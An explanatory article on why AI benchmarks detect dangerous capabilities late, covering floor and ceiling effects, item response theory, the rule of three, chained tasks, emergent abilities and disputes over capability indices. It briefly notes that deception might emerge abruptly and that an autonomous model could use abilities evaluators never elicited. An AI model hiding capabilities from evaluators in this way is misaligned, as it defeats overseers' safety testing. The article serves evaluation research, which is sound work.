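# Floor and ceiling effects in AI benchmarks and the late detection of dangerous capabilities

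## What a test can register near zero and near full marks

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, or items, that researchers give to different models to compare them. A benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones only over a limited span of ability, called its dynamic range. Below that span, scores stay near the lowest possible value even when models differ or improve, which is called a floor effect. Above it, scores bunch near the highest attainable value and testers can no longer tell the better models apart. This is called a ceiling effect, or saturation.

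Tests of people also have floor and ceiling effects. *Implications for post critical illness trial design*, a study of recovery among sepsis survivors, counts a floor effect as relevant when more than 15% of participants get the lowest score on a measure, and a ceiling effect when more than 15% get the highest. An evaluator of AI models can face a harder case, in which every available model scores zero.

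These effects matter for safety because developers have said they will act on test results. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks. The frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Because safeguards take time to prepare, developers also need lead time, the interval between the first reliable signal that a capability is coming and its arrival.

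The lead time a test can provide depends partly on arithmetic. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, worked out most of this arithmetic for human examinees long before anyone tested a language model.

### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. Ability is latent, meaning that it can't be measured directly, so the statistician assumes that it drives success and infers it from the pattern of passes and failures. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001), a standard introduction, puts ability on an arbitrary scale with zero in the middle. The scale has no ends in principle, but human examinees mostly fall between −3 and +3.

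The usual model for a single item is the two-parameter logistic curve:

P = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a test-taker passes the item, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difficulty b is the ability level at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e^a, whatever the test-taker's starting ability.

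Baker also considers the limiting case of a perfectly discriminating item, whose curve is a vertical line at, say, θ = 1.5. Everyone above 1.5 passes and everyone below it fails, so the item would be ideal for separating people just above 1.5 from people just below it, but it could not distinguish between people on the same side. Real items have gentler curves, but the steeper the curve, the narrower the range of ability over which the item is useful.

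Test information puts a number on that usefulness. For one item it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

and for a whole test it is the sum over the items. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, where success and failure are equally likely, and falls towards zero as either outcome becomes a foregone conclusion. That fits common sense, since a tester who was already nearly certain that the model would fail learns very little from watching it fail. Information converts into precision by a simple rule: the standard error of an ability estimate, meaning its typical size of error, is one divided by the square root of the test information. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, draws the practical conclusion that a tester needs items of different difficulty to measure people of different ability well.

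The same formula applies to AI models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a training run in which a model's ability rose steadily, and computed the information in each item of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy early in the run and very difficult by the end, so no small, fixed set of questions was the best choice throughout.

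### Fifty hard items and a steadily improving model

A hypothetical test has 50 items, each with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 4. The discrimination is ordinary; Baker gives 0.5 to 2 as the range in well-maintained collections of items. The difficulty is higher than usual in tests for people, but it is where an evaluator would want to put tasks that no current model can do. In this example, a developer releases one model a year, and ability starts at θ = 0 and rises by exactly one unit with each release.

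| Year (and ability θ) | Chance of passing one item | Expected passes out of 50 | Information per item | Standard error of ability, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.006 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 18% | 9 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 82% | 41 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 95% | 47.6 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 98.9% | 49.5 | 0.024 | 0.90 |
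| 8 | 99.8% | 49.9 | 0.006 | 1.9 |

The first five models are equally spaced in ability, and the odds of passing an item rise by the same factor, about 4.5, each year. Their expected passes are about 0.1, 0.5, 2.4, 9 and 25, so someone who saw only the scores would report two years of no progress, then a couple of lucky passes, then a breakthrough. The early growth is hard to see because 4.5 times a very small number is still very small. Luck can hide it further, since the year-0 model has an 88% chance of passing nothing and the year-1 model 58%. A tester would record zeros for both about half the time.

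The example assumes steady progress, which the scores could not confirm. A family of models that did not improve for two years and then improved suddenly would produce similar scores.

In the information column, each item yields about 0.0055 units at θ = 0 and 0.5625 at θ = 4, a hundredfold difference. For the whole test, the standard error is 0.19 at θ = 4, or about ten weeks of this family's progress, and 1.9 at θ = 0, or nearly two years' worth. Adding more items of the same kind is a poor remedy, because it would take about 5,000 of them to measure the year-0 model as precisely as 50 items measure the year-4 model.

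Changing the mix of items helps far more, but makes the test less precise near the threshold. Baker distinguishes screening tests from broad-range tests. A screening test has to sort examinees sharply at one cutoff, so its items should cluster as tightly as possible around that point. Items should be spread out in a broad-range test, which has to place people anywhere on the scale, though Baker warns that this reduces precision at any one point. The 50 items above make an excellent screening test for a threshold at θ = 4. If the tester replaces them with ten items at each of the difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, expected passes over the same years become roughly 7, 16, 25, 34 and 43, an almost straight line. Information at θ = 0 rises 37-fold, while information at θ = 4 drops to a little over a third of what it was.

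The spread-out test gives much earlier warning than the hard test. Suppose the capability threshold is θ = 4 and a cautious developer believes in a trend only after at least five passes on the hard test. The year-2 model would reach five passes about 9% of the time and the year-3 model about 96% of the time, so the developer gets roughly one year of warning. On the spread-out test, the rise from 7 to 16 in the first year is already more than chance would usually produce, which leaves about three years. The best possible test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore rather bad at showing that models are approaching it.

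The easier items do have to measure the same ability as the harder ones, though. Baker notes that difficulty and discrimination describe only the shape of an item's curve. The values of a and b can't establish validity, which is whether the item measures the ability in question. Ten easy chemistry questions extend the range of a weapons test only if skill at them correlates with skill at the hard part.

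### What zero passes out of fifty allows

When a model fails all 50 items, the usual error bar is misleading. The standard formula, which rests on the central limit theorem, takes the observed pass rate p̂ and computes a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) for N items. At p̂ = 0 the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this collapse on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. The formula can also be unreliable away from the extremes. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time.

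A better upper bound comes from the chance of N failures in a row, which is (1 − p)^N if the true pass rate is p. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 50 items, the bound is 6%. A model that truly passes 6% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, put the upper limit nearer 7% because they split the 5% between the two ends of the range.

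On the worked example's curve, a 6% pass rate corresponds to an ability slightly above 2. A score of zero is therefore compatible with any model up to slightly beyond the year-2 model, which is halfway from the starting point to the threshold. IRT software does not narrow this range. Baker notes that the standard estimation method returns minus infinity for an examinee with no correct answers, and that programs drop such examinees from the analysis.

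Fifty items is also a realistic size for a benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues point out that benchmarks of advanced skills are expensive to build and often have only tens to hundreds of items per task. Their examples include the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests.

Medicine has long dealt with zeros of this kind in drug trials that record no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, applies the rule of three to such trials and warns that zero detected events do not show the drug to be harmless. It asks reviewers to check how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the methods of detection were. If the investigators had no good way of noticing the side effect, 3/N bounds only the rate of detected cases, and the true rate could be higher. The same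 applies to a model's success rate when an evaluator did not get the model to try properly.

Some tests have a floor well above zero. On a 50-item multiple-choice test with four options per item, blind guessing earns about 12.5 marks on average. Baker models this with a third parameter, c, the chance of getting an item right by guessing alone, and shows that guessing always lowers the information an item provides. The loss is severe near the floor. If each of the 50 items has a 25% chance of being guessed correctly, information per item at θ = 0 falls by another factor of more than a hundred. The expected score rises from 12.6 in year 0 to 14.3 in year 2, while luck alone moves the score by about three points either way. A score near 25% can therefore conceal more ability than a score of zero on a free-answer test.

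### Why chained tasks deepen the floor

Many tasks that worry safety researchers are long. An attacker breaking into a network has to find a weakness, exploit it, gain further access and so on, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. Partchev explains that IRT assumes success on one item is independent of success on another once ability is fixed, so the probabilities multiply. If the steps of a task are independent in the same way, a model that completes each step with probability r completes ten in a row with probability r^10.

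If a task has ten independent steps and a model must get every one right, a model that is 50% reliable per step completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% reliability it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Improving from 50% to 80% per step is a big practical gain, but it raises the score by only about 11 points, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% adds almost 50.

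The floor in the worked example lasts longer when tasks have several steps. Suppose each of the 50 tasks now requires ten steps, and each step follows the old curve, with a = 1.5 and b = 4. In year 4 the model passes half of the single steps, but the expected number of completed tasks is 0.05, and the chance of a zero score is 95%. The expected number rises to about 7 in year 5, 31 in year 6 and 45 in year 7. The model now reaches half of the tasks late in year 5 instead of in year 4. The floor lengthens by more than that, roughly three years. A zero stops being the likelier result soon after year 1 on the original items, but only between year 4 and year 5 on the ten-step tasks. A tester who scored individual steps would have seen the model improve during that time.

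Independence is a strong assumption, and the real success rate can be higher or lower than it implies. If a model's failures cluster, because it either understands a task and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, ten steps at 80% could succeed together far more than 11% of the time. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will also beat the simple product. But an early slip that makes every later step harder lowers the success rate below what separate tests of each step would suggest. The multiplication shows how ordinary reliability can produce a deep floor, though it doesn't show how deep the floor is for a particular task.

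### The same thing at the ceiling

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so the same problems occur near full marks. From year 4 to year 8 the expected passes are 25, 41, 47.6, 49.5 and 49.9. The model gains as much ability between years 7 and 8 as between years 3 and 4, but its score rises by less than half a point instead of sixteen. Each item provides as little information in year 8 as it did in year 0. The rule of three also applies here, so 50 passes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. A perfect score sends the standard estimate of ability to plus infinity, which is as unhelpful as the estimate of minus infinity for a score of zero.

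The ceiling can be below full marks. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the items with low discrimination in their benchmarks had wrong official answers. If the answer key is wrong on two of 50 items, a model that answers everything correctly gets 48, and a tester might well mistake the missing two marks for room to improve.

Saturation affects a common kind of safety assessment. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls "relative capability assessments", a developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. The Forum says low saturation is one of the properties these benchmarks need, and that developers typically write harder variants once the old ones stop separating models. In the table, for example, the year-7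 and year-8 models would both often score 50 out of 50, so they would look equal in a comparison.

### Showing a danger coming and ruling one out

A developer may want warning from a test that models are approaching a threshold, and assurance that the current model has not reached it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) find both aims behind developers' "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments often assume that evaluators will observe some precursor capability before the dangerous one, and that a model which fails to show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it.

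A test at its floor may rule out a danger today but give no warning of one next year. A score of zero on the 50 hard items is nearly worthless as a forecast, since it fits a model four years from the threshold about as well as one three years away. But it is strong evidence about the present. A model at θ = 4 would pass half of the items, and its chance of failing all 50 is less than one in a million billion. Even the year-3 model would almost never fail them all.

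An easy test, by contrast, is most informative before models saturate it. Suppose experts regard some laboratory skill as what the Forum calls a bottleneck for people trying to make biological weapons. While models do poorly on an easy test of that skill, their developer can argue that the bottleneck remains, and rising scores are an early sign that it may not remain for long. Once models saturate the test, the developer can no longer use it to argue that they are safe. A perfect score does not show that they are dangerous either, because an attack would also require skills that the test does not measure.

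A score of zero is reassuring only if the evaluators drew out what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can never be sure they have done this, so evaluations can set only lower bounds on capability. Their best evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. A later project gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A confidence interval around the original 5% would not have come near 71%, because it covers only random variation within one setup. This single case shows that such gaps can occur, but not how often they do. Barnett and Thiergart allow that the problem is manageable in principle for misuse by people, since evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting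 results out of the model. They see no such limit for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

Forecasting can fail even when a test works perfectly over the right range. Evaluators are meant to detect a precursor to a dangerous capability early enough to put safeguards in place, but Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap between precursor and danger may be smaller than expected, so that models cross it between scheduled evaluations. Or the two may appear together, for instance because a single improvement in method brings both, leaving no warning period. A wider dynamic range or more frequent testing helps in the first case but not in the second, because there is nothing to measure until the dangerous capability has arrived.

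## Three views of why dangerous capability is noticed late

Floor and ceiling effects can delay the detection of a dangerous capability, but it is unclear how much of the delay they explain. Some researchers think that ability grows smoothly and that coarse tests hide the growth. Others think that some abilities arrive abruptly, so no rescaling of the scores could guarantee a warning. A third group mainly faults testers for what they measure and for treating scores as if they had units. These views overlap, and some of the people discussed below lend support to more than one.

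### Ability grows smoothly and coarse tests hide it

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a single benchmark can miss even major differences between models. In their examples, OpenAI's original GPT and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

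If that is the main problem, dangerous abilities grow at a fairly steady rate, and evaluators miss them because their benchmarks can't measure ability at the relevant level. Better benchmarks would then give earlier warning. In the worked example above, replacing 50 hard items with items of varied difficulty increased the warning time from one year to about three.

Researchers have proposed several such instruments. One replaces pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous score, which turns some apparent jumps into gradual curves. Another is the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Ho and colleagues merge many benchmarks into one scale by treating each as a single item on the logistic curve, with its own difficulty and slope. On this scale, the leading models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, even though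 the scale itself uses no information about dates or computing power.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers track pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Measuring loss requires no tasks, and loss can keep falling while a model still fails every item on a hard test. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

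The same reasoning applies at the ceiling. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compared pairs of transcripts from different models' attempts at saturated benchmarks. The transcripts still contained clues about capability that were missing from the scores.

### Some abilities arrive abruptly

A finer scale can't detect growth in a capability before it happens. Some researchers report that performance on certain tasks becomes predictable only after a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Giving a model new tools can also change its results suddenly, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. And when an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a modest gain in reliability per step can take it from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

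Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example of a change in training method. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only pretraining loss during those years would have seen almost no change while the models learned to reason.

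In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The new rate is about seven times the old one, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later fall. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

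Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what models can do at each level. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" at slightly lower losses but does not know what they will be. Pachocki adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted where on its axis particular capabilities would appear.

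A jump can also be confined to one model. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scored well above the company's earlier trend on a capability index, a rise of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored within about one point of that trend.

Measures that worked before such a change may fail after it. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, transcript judges that predated reasoning models underestimated those models, apparently because the link between a model's behaviour and its capability had changed. If warnings can fail in this way, developers need precautions that don't depend on them. Pachocki suggests limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

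### Scores have no natural units

People often plot benchmark scores over time, interpret the bends and slopes, and extend the line. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that this makes sense only if equal steps on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress. Most benchmarks are what Lizka calls a "grab-bag" of tasks, and the score is the fraction completed. When many tasks are of similar difficulty, a small gain in ability at that level raises the score sharply, while a large gain across a gap in difficulty barely changes it. Lizka compares the result to a funhouse mirror, because an analyst would have to know how the benchmark distorts progress to recover its true shape.

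FrontierMath has 300 problems in its original three tiers, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The same jump could come from a new training method that improved the model's mathematics in general, or from a single new skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. Models can also be hard to rank. If one solves 60% of the original problems and 5% of an extra-difficult set, while another solves 40% and 20%, it isn't clear which is better at mathematics.

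Lizka still accepts using scores to rank models loosely and to check whether they have reached a milestone, but objects to statements such as "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding skills". Lizka is less concerned about measures that estimate real quantities, including time horizons, the profits an AI agent makes, and how much faster people work with AI help.

Lizka doubts that combining many benchmarks would cancel the distortions, because the distortions may have common causes. For example, designers have a reason to build tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, so a large collection would contain too many tasks near those models' level of ability. Twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. Lizka would rather track specific milestones, compare sample outputs side by side, and look at real-world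 quantities such as AI usage and economic impact. Lizka offers these views tentatively, with no background in benchmarking and without knowing how distorted existing benchmarks are.

### Lewis on rulers for capability

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a more technical case and extends it to time horizons. To judge whether AI progress is speeding up, an analyst needs an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis sees two gaps between a score and what people care about. The first is between the score and the skill it samples, such as answering maths questions, and the second is between that skill and being good at maths. Scores can rank ability even if these connections are loose, but the connections must be almost exact for scores to show how far apart abilities are. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten is probably better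 at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

Lewis argues that the missing units that item response theory appears to supply come from the assumed shape of the curve. On a logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain as a rise from 88% to 98%. On a straight line, the first rise would count nearly four times as much as the second. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and got almost identical fits, so the data hardly favour either. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the broad trend looks much the same whichever curve the analyst picks.

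A bigger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. If AI progress were slowing, but each new benchmark were only slightly harder than the last and separated models over a narrower range of ability, the two changes could cancel out and leave a straight line. Separating them in an index requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that assumption and thinks the data are too sparse to support strong conclusions. An item bank for human tests may hold hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

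Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but Lewis finds that taking them at face value leads to strange conclusions. The 50% time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a greater advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. The exponential growth in time horizons would then reflect how humans work and be compatible with roughly linear progress in AI.

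### Two indices with one possible artefact

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and describes this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Lewis argues that the two measures may agree because they share a distortion. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separately built measures would normally be.

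The ECI acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. It also coincides with a wave of new benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models would be expected to do well. When Lewis reran Epoch AI's code, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards the new models' strengths, making steady progress look like acceleration.

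METR's task collection is similarly divided. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short actions to the longer tasks. Because a long task resembles a chain of short actions, steady improvement would produce a steeper slope on the longer tasks than on the short actions. In Lewis's summary, the slope of both measures may have changed because testers "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

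Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The new benchmarks may truly discriminate better between models, in which case the index is right to allow for it. Older benchmarks may also seem to discriminate poorly only because recent models score near their ceilings. WeirdML, which has lower discrimination, showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's account but is evidence from only one benchmark.

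Differences in units also distort comparisons of pretraining loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, or word fragments, than OpenAI's do. This lowers their loss per token, so comparing that figure directly would make them look closer to any fixed limit.

For safety, the gap between what a test measures and the danger itself matters most. A smooth curve of general capability doesn't show the point at which a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon. *There is no IQ for AI* criticises the idea of a single axis of AI intelligence, which hardly anyone would endorse if asked but which still shapes how people think about AI progress. Lewis recommends arguing about specific risks in their own terms. For cybersecurity, that means looking at incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and cyber evaluation results, though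 each is imperfect.

### What a scale without units can still do

Defenders of these scales can concede the point about units. A developer who needs lead time wants to know which tasks the next models will pass and roughly when, and it can check those forecasts without deciding whether one advance was twice as large as another. One reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* suggested to Lizka that if someone warps the axis until past progress forms a straight line, the line may still predict well, and asked for a counterexample.

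An index value also yields testable predictions. Epoch AI converts each ECI value back into the score that a model at that level should get on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also used their scale to predict time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. But they chose the held-out models at random, so the check did not test how well the scale forecasts a new generation of models. If the two measures share an artefact, as Lewis suspects, that would also improve the fit.

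*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a harder test. It uses earlier generations of models to estimate the best scores reachable with a given amount of pretraining computation, then checks those estimates against later releases. On four of six tasks, the share of later models that scored within the predicted limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another demanding test, in which a capability estimate has to predict the top 20% of scores on an unseen subtask from the bottom 80%. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a way to calculate margins of error for predictions about untested models.

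Lewis acknowledges that AI measurement might mature as thermometry did. Scientists gradually developed a sound temperature scale even though mercury freezes, alcohol boils, and thermometers made with the two liquids disagree slightly in between. But the successful forecasts in AI so far have been of results on other tests, so a critic can accept them all and still doubt that they extend to a dangerous task that no benchmark contains.

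### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on seven questions:

1. **Is progress smooth while scores stay at zero?** If finer measures rise steadily under the floor, coarse scoring is to blame for late detection. If they also stay flat and then jump, better scoring would not have helped.
2. **How many low scores come from small budgets and few attempts?** A model may fail because testers allowed it too little text or too few tries. An apparent jump in ability might then be a change in the testing.
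3. **Does partial credit predict full success?** Those who expect smooth growth treat completed steps as early warning. Those who expect jumps reply that a model can complete most of the steps for a long time without ever finishing the task.
4. **Does item response theory widen the range of measurement?** Ho and colleagues say that linking easy and hard benchmarks does this. Lewis questions whether distances on the combined scale mean anything.
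5. **Is human working time a sound scale of difficulty?** Lizka considers it one of the more natural units, while Lewis thinks its exponential growth may come from the way people work.
6. **What happens when models reach the top of the scale?** Testers can write harder tasks or study transcripts, but new tasks may change what the scale measures.
7. **Have these measures given warning in time?** A scale with no natural units could still prove its worth by giving developers time to prepare, and a well-built one could fail to.

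## Is progress smooth while scores stay at zero?

Researchers have argued over this question since 2022, using the term "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training computation increases, scores for such an ability stay near zero or chance over a long range, then rise steeply. Many of the paper's examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On one arithmetic test, which mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation. GPT-3 then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and LaMDA at 68 billion.

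A flat score can mislead experts about its cause. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major changes to architecture that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

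Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as deception might emerge in the same way. They also noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answer rose with model size while their scores stayed near random. Critics later built on this observation, but Wei and colleagues did not think it explained the jumps, and it did not let them predict the model size at which a jump would come.

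### How exact-match scoring turns a slope into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters N, for some constants c > 0 and α < 0:

loss = (N/c)^α

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

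p = e^(−loss)

An exact-match score gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The exponent L has the same effect here as the number of steps in a chained task. In the hypothetical model family below, loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, and answers are five tokens long.

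| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Exact match | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The last column shows no sign of a breakthrough. But on a 100-question test scored by exact match, the smallest model would almost certainly get zero, and the 1-billion model would get zero about half the time. A tester would need about 22,000 questions to expect one correct answer from the smallest model.

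The derivation is valid given its assumptions, although Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that token errors are not really independent. A bigger problem is that the argument needs the probability of correct tokens on one particular task to rise smoothly. Scaling laws, the observed regularities linking loss to model size, data and computation, show only that loss falls smoothly when averaged over a large body of text. That average can fall steadily while the loss on one narrow skill stays flat for a long time and then drops.

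### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Performance on this measure improved smoothly with size.

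They also kept the exact-match score and generated more test questions. With the larger test set, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, including the small models that had seemed unable to do them. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This is good evidence that, for these two tasks, the floor was an artefact of strict scoring and too few questions.

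Their survey of BIG-Bench was broader but less direct, because most of the models were private and the researchers had to work from published results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, so the percentage is not just a result of those two being nearly the only ones used. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the researchers could rescore some of the multiple-choice tasks on which its performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

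Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model result. The researchers wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. They objected to some of the past claims, and warned that a search through so many combinations of task, metric and model family would probably turn up a few jumps by chance.

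### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

A continuous metric removes only the jumps caused by scoring. A small change in a model's probabilities then produces a small change in score, but the probabilities themselves may still change abruptly as the model grows. If the probability of a correct answer stays flat and then climbs, any accurate measure of it will do the same.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. They repeatedly tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 datasets during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On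 the other four, which contained school maths problems and examinations in many subjects, each in English and Chinese versions, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score for the two examination sets, MMLU and C-Eval. Both measures had a tipping point at about the same loss as accuracy. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also saw emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, even when they used a continuous measure based on probability.

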